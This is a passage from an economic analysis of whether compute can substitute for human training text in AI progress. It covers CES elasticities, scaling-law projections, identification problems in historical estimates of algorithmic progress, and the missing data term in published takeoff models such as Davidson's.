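In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to this kind of training. They expect it to work for AI research too, where AI agents can quickly test whether a change helps. But they think progress in biology may depend on real-world feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

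In the production function, a biological check uses laboratory time as well as compute. If a laboratory can run 1,000 experiments a month, a model that proposes a million still gets only 1,000 results. More compute may help it choose better experiments, but with the number of experiments fixed, g levels off. Noise uses up more of the laboratory's capacity, because halving the random error in a measurement takes four times as many repeats. Laboratory capacity is then the scarce input, and more text would not increase it.

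It is uncertain how much generated data can improve models, even in mathematics. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained existing models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of generated problems and solutions. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 71.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their fitted curve predicts 81.6% at 300 billion tokens and only 83.2% at 4 trillion, which looks like a ceiling. But 300 billion tokens is almost 70 times the largest amount they tested, and their curves also predict that a model with 3 billion parameters would outperform the larger one at a trillion tokens. The apparent ceiling is therefore weak evidence about the limits of this method, and weaker still about the limits of methods that check each answer.

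### Different elasticities in different fields

If the compute needed to produce each unit of useful data is roughly constant in one field and g has a ceiling in another, the elasticity between compute and human data differs between them, even when developers train the same kind of model for both. Roberts and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their experiment with scarce text, rewrites improved the loss on mathematics and code at every budget, but on general question answering they helped only after the equivalent of six passes.

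Suppose two fields start from the compute-optimal mix with exponents of 0.35, and the supply of human data stops growing. In the first field, a negligible amount of compute can produce all the data needed, while in the second, compute can't produce any.

| Increase in compute | Reducible loss, data can be generated | Reducible loss, data fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 67% | 72% |
| 100 times | 45% | 60% |
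| 10,000 times | 20% | 52% |

After a tenfold increase in compute, the two fields look similar, and a single elasticity would fit both quite well. After a 10,000-fold increase, the first field is still improving steadily and the second has almost stopped. An economy-wide σ estimated early on would be too low for software and too high for much of biology, and averaging their elasticities would not give an accurate value for either.

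## Does better software save compute or data, and can the records tell?

Developers who are short of text can also look for better methods. On the best-known estimate, software improvements have cut the compute needed for a given performance by nearly two thirds a year. Researchers can't tell from historical records how much of this progress also reduced the need for text unless they first assume how easily compute replaces data. Controlled experiments can separate the savings in compute from the savings in text.

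### Compute-saving and data-saving methods

Write a model's performance as

Y = Q(A_C × C, A_D × D)

A_C is the level of compute-augmenting progress, and A_D is the level of data-augmenting progress. Developers use each token once here, so D is also the amount of unique data.

How much the difference matters depends on σ. The table shows what one more doubling of each kind of progress would add to output in a CES function with equal weights, if effective compute (A_C × C) has already grown eightfold and effective data (A_D × D) has not grown.

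| σ | Gain from doubling A_C | Gain from doubling A_D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 80% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 71% | 23% |

When σ is 0.5, the next doubling of A_C after this one adds 3% to output, and all future doublings together add less than 13%. Data-saving methods relieve the data shortage directly. When σ is 1, compute-saving and data-saving progress are interchangeable, because output depends only on their product. When σ is 2, a forecaster who mistakes one kind for the other will get the pace of progress wrong, but both kinds remain useful.

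In the Chinchilla law, a data-saving method also saves compute. Suppose better methods multiply the value of each parameter by A_N and the value of each token by A_D. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, effective compute is then A_N × A_D × C, which means that

A_C = A_N × A_D

If each token becomes worth two, a developer can train on half as many and use half the compute. An estimate of the compute saved therefore gives only the product of A_N and A_D, but the amount of text needed depends on how the progress is split between them. With equal exponents, the compute-optimal amount of text grows as √(C × A_N/A_D). If compute grows fourfold a year and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.7 a year, the text needed grows 1.2-fold a year if all the progress is in A_D, 2-fold if it is evenly split, and 3.3-fold if it is all in A_N. Only raising A_D lowers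 the loss that a developer with fixed text and unlimited compute could reach.

### What the historical estimates measure

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated both kinds of progress from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They used the Chinchilla formula but let effective parameters and effective data each grow at a constant rate. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which gives the factor of 2.7 a year.

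The study by Ho and colleagues is less reliable on how this progress divides between parameters and data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite the study as finding that most progress was data-augmenting, which would imply that data will not become a bottleneck. But newer models tend to be larger and to train on more text, so the effects of date, model size and data are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of their model. The version they chose explained about 91% of the variation in data held back for testing, and versions in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time explained 88 to 91%. The records therefore give little basis for choosing between quite different accounts of how methods improved. An earlier study of image classifiers by Erdil and Besiroglu, using a similar approach, found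 mostly compute-augmenting progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested historical methods by rerunning them. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most of the other changes they tested each cut compute by less than a factor of two. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they accounted for a 3,360-fold total saving since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that saving came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute.

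The larger change was the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and the other was the switch from OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size to DeepMind's 2022 advice, which cut it by a factor of 3.7. The switch saves compute by training smaller models on more text. It is a move along an isoquant to a cheaper mix of inputs, and a developer who has run out of text cannot make it. For the transformer, the experiments do not show whether A_N or A_D rose, because the researchers had plenty of text and measured savings only in compute. The estimate of 352 also depends on a long extrapolation, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

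Other studies have the same limitation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides progress into compute, methods that all companies share, and advantages of particular companies and models. Training compute for the top models rose almost 5,000-fold, far more than the compute equivalent of the shared methods or the company advantages. In this analysis, a company's better text would count as an advantage in compute.

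Estimates of total progress also depend heavily on how much compute is assumed to help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a constant, k, for how much a model improves with extra compute. If k is lower, more of the observed improvement must come from better methods. The estimated annual gain in algorithmic quality is 8-fold with a k of 0.18, from Meta's first Llama models, and 4-fold with a k of 0.20, from Llama 2.

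### Better data can use up more text

Several researchers now think that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that the term is misleading for the progress that remains after subtracting the effect of compute. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), also considers it possible that most software progress comes from better data.

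Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining training recipes and datasets from different years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's in 2019 to that of the recent open model OLMo-2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to much larger collections filtered by a trained classifier. The newer data contributed more than the newer recipes, although Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little.

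Better data in this sense is different from data-augmenting progress. Suppose a filter keeps the best 10% of web pages, and each token it keeps is worth five ordinary ones. A developer with more text than it can train on gains a factor of five, because all its compute now goes to better text. But a developer who was already using all the text is left with half as much effective data, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The filter hurts this developer unless it can be made less strict. Sedova and colleagues' experiments had this problem when they kept only the top 1% of pages.

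The largest saving from better data that Gundlach and colleagues cite is tenfold, for a filtered web collection called DCLM. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Even with a tenfold saving, a filter that discards more than nine tenths of the text reduces the total effective data. Other improvements, such as recovering text that earlier programs failed to extract from web pages, add to the supply. So even if better data explains most progress, a forecaster can't tell from that alone whether the next shortage of text will be milder.

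### Why the records fit any elasticity

In 1978, the economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that no one can work out both σ and the direction of technical progress from records of this kind, even perfect ones. Suppose a historian knows a firm's output, inputs and input prices in every year. If the firm minimises its costs, the ratio of input prices equals the marginal rate of substitution, so each year's record gives one point on an isoquant and the slope at that point. By the next year, better methods have moved the isoquants. The historian never sees two points on the same curve, so can't tell whether the slope changed because the firm moved along the curve or because the curve changed.

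For the CES function, the relationship is

growth of MRS = (1/σ) × growth of C/D + ((σ − 1)/σ) × (growth of A_D − growth of A_C)

where each growth rate is the change in the logarithm. This equation and the growth of output give the historian two equations a year, but there are three unknowns: σ, the growth of A_C and the growth of A_D.

Suppose the records show that compute per token doubles every year, while the price of a token relative to an operation quadruples. Each row of the next table fits these records exactly.

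| Assumed σ | Direction of progress that fits |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | A_D/A_C grows 1.6-fold a year |
| 0.5 | A_C and A_D grow equally fast |
| 0.8 | A_C/A_D grows 8-fold a year |
| 2 | A_D/A_C grows 8-fold a year |

These explanations of the same past imply different futures. If the supply of text stopped growing and methods stopped improving, more compute could raise output without limit in the last row, but only up to a ceiling in the others. The theorem holds for production functions with constant returns to scale in general, not only the CES function, provided that technical progress can take any course.

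Researchers can get around this problem by making assumptions about progress, for instance that A_C and A_D each grow at a constant rate. They could then estimate σ from years in which compute per token grew unusually fast. The history of AI offers few such years, since compute and training sets have grown together while methods improved. Ho and colleagues also observe several models a year with different mixes of parameters and data, but this helps only if developers who chose different mixes had equally good methods. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Whitfill suggests that correcting for the link between a developer's compute and its efficiency could reduce the estimated progress about tenfold.

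The records for AI also lack prices. Laboratories do not publish what they spend on data, and Cunningham and colleagues found very few outside estimates. These figures would help because, if a firm minimises costs and has constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending shows how strongly output responds to that input. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected 78 data deals from public sources but note that most deals are private. The terms they found are hard to convert into a price per token. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 each, which is about 5 cents a token for a book of 80,000 words. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, worth over $250 million across five years, was paid partly in credits for using OpenAI's models. Even complete spending records would not solve the problem that Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez identified.

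### Two elasticities from 27 observations

Whitfill and Wu's estimates for researchers and computing power, 2.58 and −0.10, show how much can depend on an assumption about technical progress. Both come from the same 27 observations, each covering one of four AI companies in one year between 2014 and 2024. (A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

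In the first version, the inputs are researchers and operations. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought many more of them per researcher, which suggests that the two substitute easily for each other. In the second version, the inputs are researchers and experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies did not replace experiments with researchers. This suggests that researchers and experiments are needed in nearly fixed proportions.

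To count experiments, Whitfill and Wu divide research compute by the compute used to train the company's models. This amounts to assuming that an operation becomes less useful for research as models grow, the reverse of compute-augmenting progress. The first version assumes an operation's usefulness stays constant. The two versions therefore assume different directions of technical change and get different elasticities from the same records, as the 1978 theorem would lead us to expect.

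The standard errors do not reflect this problem. Including uncertainty in the underlying data, they are 0.66 and 0.42, much smaller than the gap between the estimates. The companies also did not report their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain why that regression seems to fit 98% of the variation. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs. Using a different constant ratio would not change either elasticity, but both could change if the ratio varied over time.

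Anyone estimating the elasticity between compute and data would face a similar choice of units. They could count tokens of raw web text, tokens of filtered text, or tokens adjusted for their value to a large model, and each choice builds in an assumption about A_D.

### A formula printed upside down

Published elasticities for computer vision contain a simpler problem. Li and colleagues report values between 0.67 and 0.98 for pairs of inputs to an image classifier, but the formulas in their appendix always give values above 1. The reported values are the reciprocals of what the formulas give. For a law with a data term α/D^a and a training-steps term β/T^b, the correct elasticity is

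σ = (u + v) / ((1 + b) × u + (1 + a) × v), with u = aα/D^a and v = bβ/T^b

The printed formula has its numerator and denominator reversed. It also multiplies by D^a and T^b where it should divide by them, and this second error affects the reported values. Correcting both errors leaves every elasticity below 1 but changes some of them considerably. For tasks with two classes, such as telling faulty parts from sound ones, Li and colleagues report an elasticity of 0.98 both between data and training steps and between data and model size, which they describe as almost Cobb–Douglas. With the corrected formula, their published constants give about 0.88 and 0.75, respectively. For tasks with 500 classes, both values stay near 0.7.

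This law counts repeated examples as extra training steps, not extra data, so it also gives an elasticity between compute and unique data, which Li and colleagues do not calculate. If developers divide compute optimally between training steps and model size, the constants imply a σ of 0.81 to 0.98 for two classes and 0.69 to 0.83 for 500. These values are for adapting a small pretrained image model.

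### What experiments can separate

An experimenter can hold methods fixed and change only the inputs, which gives many points on the same isoquant. The experiments on repeated text therefore provide evidence about substitution that no history of released models could.

Researchers could find the direction of progress without a value for σ by comparing an old method with a new one in two tests. In the first, text is plentiful and compute is limited, so the reduction in compute at equal loss gives A_C. In the second, text is limited and compute is so plentiful that more would not help, so the reduction in text at equal loss gives A_D. If the new method needs a third of the compute in the first test but just as much text in the second, then A_C is 3 and A_D is 1, and the method would not relieve a shortage of text. If it needs a third of the compute in the first and a third of the text in the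 second, all of its progress is data-augmenting.

Existing studies usually cover only one of these situations. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer and the LSTM in the first, and Kim and colleagues reported a fivefold saving from regularisation and ensembles in the second. Patel and Han's design could cover both if it included runs with a fixed stock of raw text, so that stricter filtering left less to train on. All the runs would have to be tested on the same text, because losses on different texts are not comparable.

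Small experiments can still mislead. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, so a test at one small budget would have understated it. The savings from different methods also overlap. Those that Gundlach and colleagues measured separately multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the methods together saved only a factor of 7.9.

Experiments on existing methods also cannot show what researchers will discover next. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past methods may have worked best at large scale because developers expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would use it well. By the same reasoning, developers had little incentive to save text while it was abundant. The past growth of A_D may therefore understate how fast it could grow once text is scarce.

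## How does the elasticity change a projected growth path?

If compute grows fourfold and text grows 3% each year, a forecaster who assumes a σ of 0.75 will project about a sevenfold rise in output over five years, while one who assumes a σ of 2 will project a more than 270-fold rise. Both projections start at the same pace, but growth then slows toward the growth rate of text if σ is below 1 and speeds up toward that of compute if σ is above 1.

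### Ten years with a constant elasticity

This projection uses the CES function with equal weights (a = ½) and measures compute (C) and unique data (U) in units of their present amounts. After t years, C is 4^t and U is 1.03^t. It assumes that methods stay the same and that output does not feed back into either input. The pace in the last column is the growth rate at that moment, written as an annual multiple.

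| σ | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Compute's share after 5 years | Pace after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0% | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0.1% | 1.03 |
| 0.75 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 9% | 1.17 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 114 | 32% | 1.59 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 34 | 1,187 | 50% | 2.03 |
| 1.1 | 58 | 8,500 | 65% | 2.49 |
| 2 | 274 | 263,000 | 97% | 3.83 |
| ∞ (perfect substitutes) | 513 | 524,000 | 99.9% | 3.99 |

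Except with fixed proportions, every path starts at a pace of 2.03. To see why they separate, differentiate the CES function, measuring growth as the change in the logarithm:

growth of Y = s × growth of C + (1 − s) × growth of U

s = a·C^ρ / [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·U^ρ]

Growth is therefore a weighted average of the growth of the two inputs. The weight s is the percentage by which output rises when compute rises by 1%. For a developer that minimises its costs, s is also compute's share of spending. The ratio of the two shares is

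s/(1 − s) = a/(1 − a) × (C/U)^ρ

and C/U rises 3.9-fold every year. At σ = 0.75, ρ is −⅓, so the ratio of compute's share to data's falls by 36% a year. After ten years compute's share is 1%, and output grows by about 4.5% a year. At σ = 2, the ratio nearly doubles each year, and growth soon depends almost entirely on compute. Only at σ = 1 do the shares stay constant.

At σ = 0.75, the compute term, C^(−⅓), shrinks toward zero as compute grows, so output approaches a ceiling of (½ × U^(−⅓))^(−3), or eight times the data index U. This ceiling is 9.3 after five years and 10.8 after ten, and the projected path is already close to it. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the data index, which is too distant to matter, since output has reached only about a sixth of it after ten years.

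When σ is above 1, output growth speeds up even if neither input's growth does. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model of the whole economy on this effect and called the substitutability between information and conventional inputs the key question. In the simulation quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, labour is constant, capital-augmenting progress runs at 10% a year, and σ between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income rises and growth speeds up, although the rate of innovation never changes. In the table above, the acceleration has a limit because output growth is a weighted average of the inputs' growth rates, so it can approach the faster input's fourfold rise each year but never exceed it.

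Rising spending on data relative to compute would suggest that σ is below 1, but the absence of such a rise would prove little. *Natural resources and economic growth* (Groth, 2015) describes a similar case for raw materials. When σ is below 1, markets tend to raise the income share of the input that is becoming scarcer, yet the share of natural resources has not been rising. That record is consistent with a σ below 1 only if better methods have greatly raised output per unit of resources.

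### Which input needs the careful forecast

A million-fold rise in compute over ten years is a strong assumption. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on this trend developers will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so compute may grow more slowly after that unless developers add chips faster.

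Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for two more years and then 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of the total power of new AI chips. The ten-year projection falls from 263,000 to 6,200 at σ = 2, but only from 10.4 to 9.6 at σ = 0.75.

Unlike growth in compute, growth in the supply of text matters more when σ is low. If the supply grows by 10% a year instead of 3%, the ten-year projection nearly doubles, to 20, at σ = 0.75, but rises by only 0.1% at σ = 2. A forecaster who believes that σ is well below 1 should therefore study the supply of text, and methods that reduce the need for it, more closely than the number of chips.

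### Why the dividing line is 1

Economists worked out the importance of σ = 1 in the 1970s, when they asked whether an economy could survive running out of oil. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Meadows and colleagues at MIT, had predicted that finite resources would end economic growth. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal, Robert Solow, and Joseph Stiglitz replied with models in 1974. Stiglitz named three forces that could offset a resource limit: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital, and returns to scale.

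In Groth's version of their model, an economy makes output from capital, labour and a resource such as oil. It can add to its capital by consuming less than it produces. The total stock of oil is finite, so the amount used each year must eventually fall toward zero. The outcome then depends on σ between oil and the other inputs:

- If σ is above 1, capital and labour can produce output without any oil, so running out is survivable.
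- If σ is below 1, output per barrel has a maximum, however much capital there is. A finite number of barrels can then produce only a finite amount of output over all future time, and without technical progress production must dwindle to nothing.
- If σ is exactly 1, output is zero without oil, but output per barrel has no maximum. Ever more capital could in principle make up for ever less oil.

In the third case, where the elasticity is one, Solow found the condition under which a finite stock of oil can sustain constant consumption forever. Suppose output is K^a × L^b × R^c, where K is capital that does not wear out, L is a constant labour force and R is the oil used each year. If the economy invests a constant amount each year, K grows in proportion to time, t. To keep output constant, R must then fall in proportion to t^(−a/c). The total oil used over an infinite future is finite only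 if a/c is greater than 1, so constant consumption is possible if capital's exponent exceeds oil's. Groth notes that, in practice, capital's share of income is many times that of resources.

Solow summed up the easy case in a lecture: "The world can, in effect, get along without natural resources." *Can the World Get Along Without Natural Resources?* (Fix, 2020) quotes this line critically. Critics such as Herman Daly and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen doubted that the easy case was realistic, arguing in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, ed., 1979) that physical laws make resources essential. Groth accepts part of this criticism, arguing that at least some minimum physical amount of the resource is needed for it to be of any use, and that σ may become very different from today's if the ratio of capital to resources grows without limit.

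Stiglitz, in his chapter of Smith's collection, also warned that how easily a resource can be replaced today does not settle whether it is essential. The long-run outcome depends on the elasticity as the resource input approaches zero. For AI, this corresponds to the elasticity as the ratio of compute to text becomes very large.

Unlike oil, text can be reused. Stiglitz observed that when one person burns a unit of coal, nobody else can have it. A developer can train every future model on the same library, so the input of text never has to fall and Solow's condition on the exponents is unnecessary. With σ below 1, an oil economy without technical progress collapses, while AI performance only levels off or grows only as fast as the library. Text is more like a renewable resource harvested at a constant sustainable rate. In Groth's model of that case, a constant population can keep its consumption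 steady forever without technical progress, but needs it for lasting growth.

Progress that makes better use of the resource helps in both cases. The coal needed to generate a kilowatt-hour fell from nearly seven pounds in 1900 to less than one in the 1960s, according to figures from Dasgupta that Groth cites. If σ is below 1, AI output grows in the long run at the growth rate of text plus the rate of data-augmenting progress. For example, if better methods made each token 30% more effective every year, the ten-year projection at σ = 0.75 would rise from 10 to 137.

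Dasgupta and Heal also modelled a single discovery, such as a lasting source of energy, that arrives at an unknown date and makes the resource inessential. A way to generate useful training data with a constant amount of compute per unit would likewise make text inessential.

### The path under the Chinchilla law

The elasticity between compute and text is not constant in the Chinchilla law, so the CES paths only approximate its projections. To run the law itself, set both exponents to 0.35, start from the compute-optimal mix, and hold the text fixed. If developers use each token once, they can spend extra compute only on larger models, and after t years

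reducible loss = ½ × 4^(−0.35t) + ½

as a share of its starting value. The first term is the size term and the second is the data term. If text were unlimited, developers would enlarge the model and the training set together, and the loss would be 4^(−0.175t).

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. The fifth column below assumes they use the model size and number of passes that give the lowest loss. The value of repeated tokens follows the 2023 law of Muennighoff and colleagues, without its discount for large models.

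| Years | Compute | Loss, unlimited text | Loss, fixed text, one pass | Loss, fixed text, repeated | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 17 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 59 |
| Limit | infinite | 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | |

In the first year, the shortage of text has little effect. Even with one pass over the text, a developer gets almost 90% of the improvement that unlimited text would allow. After five years the loss is 0.54, close to its floor of 0.50, and the next five years of growth in compute lower it by only 0.04. If the text grew by 3% a year, this would hardly change, because the data term would take 67 years to halve.

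With repetition, the loss stays within 0.02 of the unlimited path for three years and reaches 0.34 after five, after which progress slows as well. Because the text needed doubles each year, a method that makes the same text worth m times as much postpones the shortage by log₂(m) years. Repetition can make text worth up to 16.4 times its length, a delay of about four years. The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimate for strong regularisation and ensembles would delay the shortage by 2.4 years, though it may overlap with the saving from repetition.

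These four years are probably an overestimate for ordinary training, because the calculation assumes that extra passes never do harm. A single pass over a fixed text can yield at most as much improvement as 2.9 years of growth with unlimited text, and harmless repetition raises this limit to 6.9 years. But Lovelace and colleagues, whose law includes a penalty for overfitting, found that training on 100 million tokens can at best match a compute-optimal run on about 11 times as many. That would correspond to about three and a half years of growth with unlimited text.

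The scaling law gives a loss and the CES paths give an index of output, so we need a common measure to compare them. The next table gives the compute that would achieve the same result if text had grown in balance with compute, in proportion to its square root. This measure depends only on the isoquants. All rows except the last assume that text grows by 3% a year.

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years |
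|---|---|---|
| CES, σ = 0.75 | 14 | 26 |
| Chinchilla law, one pass | 41 | 90 |
| CES, σ = 1 | 110 | 13,000 |
| Chinchilla law with repetition | 560 | 14,000 |
| CES, σ = 2 | 770 | 990,000 |
| Unlimited text | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

No single σ reproduces the whole path of the law with repetition. After five years, the law lies between the CES paths for σ = 1 and σ = 2, so a forecaster who fitted a constant elasticity to those years would conclude that compute and text are gross substitutes. After ten years, it is level with the σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) path. By year 15, the Cobb–Douglas path reaches 1.4 million, but the law with repetition cannot exceed about 34,000, however fast compute grows.

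### Curves need a common starting point

The first table compares different values of σ fairly because all its curves pass through the same point, with the same shares. The shares would differ if a modeller measured compute in units a thousandth as large, so that C started at 1,000, but left a at ½. Compute's starting share would then be 9% if σ were 0.75 and 97% if σ were 2. At σ = 0.75, output would grow 1.5-fold in five years instead of 6.9-fold, even though only the units had changed.

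Cantore and Levine (2011), in *Getting Normalization Right*, trace the problem to the weights. Economists often call these "share" parameters, but outside the Cobb–Douglas case they equal actual shares only if the units are chosen to make them equal. Cantore and Levine compare them to the constant in Newton's law of gravitation, whose value depends on the units of mass, distance and force. In a Cobb–Douglas function, changing the units only multiplies output by a constant, which may be why modellers used to that function overlook the issue.

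The usual remedy is normalization, and *The normalized CES production function*, by Klump, McAdam and Willman, surveys it. The modeller divides each input by its amount at a chosen baseline and sets the weights to the shares at that baseline. All the curves then have the same output and marginal rate of substitution at the baseline, and differ only in how fast that rate changes.

With normalization, the modeller still has to choose a baseline. Temple (2012), in *The calibration of CES production functions*, considers normalization a good way to set the constants when the data exist, but objects to claims that it isolates the effect of changing σ. In the growth paths above, moving the baseline further back makes the two values of σ appear to differ much more. If the shares were equal five years ago instead of today, and the inputs have grown at the same rates since, the projection for the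 next five years falls from 6.9-fold to 1.5-fold at σ = 0.75 and rises from 274-fold to 961-fold at σ = 2.

### Starting weights can outweigh σ

Equal weights are only a convenience. The next table varies compute's starting share.

| σ | Share 10%, 5 years | Share 90%, 5 years | Share 10%, 10 years | Share 90%, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 159 | 1.8 | 1,016 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 520 | 5.2 | 270,000 |
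| 2 | 17 | 836 | 10,700 | 850,000 |

After five years, the path with gross complements and a large compute share reaches 159, while the path with gross substitutes and a small compute share reaches 17. After ten years the second path is ahead, because the first is approaching its ceiling of 1,000 times the data index and the second has no ceiling. So the starting share matters at least as much as σ in a short forecast, and σ becomes more important as the forecast lengthens.

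Nobody knows the right starting value for data's share of spending, and low spending on data today would not show that text will remain unimportant. Under the Chinchilla law, extra text has no marginal value at the compute-optimal mix, so data's share would be zero at the start of a shortage that later stops progress almost completely.

### Loss is not capability or economic value

The numbers along a growth path depend on how we measure output, but the elasticity σ does not. If a model's value rose with the square of the CES index, the five-year figure at σ = 0.75 would be 47 instead of 6.9. The model's value would still have a ceiling, because changing the measure of output does not lower the minimum loss the model can reach with its training text.

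Hao and Merrill offer one way to convert a model's loss into revenue. They assume that each customer will pay for a model only if its quality exceeds some threshold, and that the density of customers with a threshold of q is proportional to 1/q^(1+γ). When γ is high, most customers will pay for a model of fairly low quality, so further improvements attract few more. When γ is −1, the highest price a developer can charge rises linearly with quality.

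If quality is taken as the inverse of reducible loss, their formula can be applied to the five-year losses of 0.30 with unlimited text and 0.54 with fixed text and one pass. The shortage then removes 35% of the gain in that highest price if γ is 1, half if γ is 0, and 65% if γ is −1. Hao and Merrill did not measure γ directly. They calculate that it would have to be about −0.77 for current growth in training spending to maximise profit, and at that value the shortage removes 61%. But this inference assumes that developers are spending the right amount, which a forecaster would want to check.

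Capability can also keep rising when the loss on ordinary text levels off. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. The Chinchilla law doesn't cover these models' training on checkable problems or the extra compute they use to work through each question.

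## What do published models assume about data?

Two of the main models that link AI progress to economic growth, Tom Davidson's from 2023 and Epoch AI's from 2025, have no term for training data. Omitting it implies either that data keep pace with compute or that compute can replace data without limit. Hao and Merrill assume the other extreme, that compute and data are used in fixed proportions. On that assumption, a firm that has run out of text should spend less on training as chips get cheaper. Under the Chinchilla law, its spending should also fall, but by much less.

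### What a missing term means

Let F(C, U) be the performance that developers can get from compute C and unique data U. A forecaster who leaves data out writes performance as G(C), a function of compute alone. This can be accurate if the supply of data rises with compute, so that U = h(C) and G(C) = F(C, h(C)). Under the Chinchilla law with equal exponents, data must then grow in proportion to √C.

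G(C) can also be accurate if developers can make useful data with a constant amount of compute per token, because running out of human text then raises the compute needed only once.

Forecasters usually estimate G from past training runs, in which compute and data grew together. Davidson, for instance, judges the effect of scale partly from the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which used about 300 times more compute and also far more text. In principle, a forecaster could instead estimate G from training runs that all used the same body of text, and the curve would flatten as data ran short.

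The assumption that data supply will keep pace with compute is already hard to defend for public text, which is growing far too slowly. A forecast that leaves out data as an input now depends mainly on the assumption that repeated data, generated text and methods that need less data can make up for the shortfall.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

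His method is to divide a distance by a speed. The distance is the increase in effective compute between the two milestones, for which his best guess is a factor of 10,000 and his plausible range runs from about 10 to 100 million. The speed comes from

effective compute in the largest training run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of three growth rates. With human investment alone, Davidson got an average of about half an order of magnitude a year, which crosses the gap in eight years. When he added the effect of AI speeding up research and production, his best-guess scenario took about five years. The median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs was about three.

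The rest of the model also leaves data out. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity term. In the simplest version, which Davidson sets out in his full *Takeoff speeds report*, world output is

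Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

where K is capital, L is labour and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. C here is the compute that runs finished AI systems, so this equation doesn't need a data term. The place for one is the step before it, where the size of the largest training run determines f.

Davidson does model other bottlenecks. His best guess for how well abundant output in some tasks makes up for scarcity in others corresponds to a σ of two thirds. With that value, automating half of all tasks can raise output at most eightfold, however many AIs do those tasks. But this elasticity is between tasks in the economy and does not limit training.

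He lists the model's omission of data and environments (the simulated settings in which AI systems practise) among its limitations. He notes that takeoff could be slower if these inputs take a long time to increase, or faster if they increase quickly. He suggests that a fuller framework might define a "FLOP-data gap" (FLOP are floating-point operations), which developers could cross with more data or more compute. Modellers would still have to choose the elasticity between the two. If the gap were a weighted sum of orders of magnitude of compute and of data, the function would be Cobb–Douglas, and developers with enough compute could cross it with almost no data, which is impossible under the Chinchilla law.

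Davidson's model does not explicitly include text, but we can estimate how much it requires from the Chinchilla law. With equal exponents, raising effective compute by a factor G takes √G/A_D times as much text, where A_D is the gain from data-saving methods. Crossing Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in effective compute therefore takes 100 times as much text if better methods save only compute. In his eight-year calculation, software improves about 12-fold. Even if all of that improvement made text more effective, developers would need about 8 times as much text. At 3% a year, the supply of text grows 1.27-fold in eight years.

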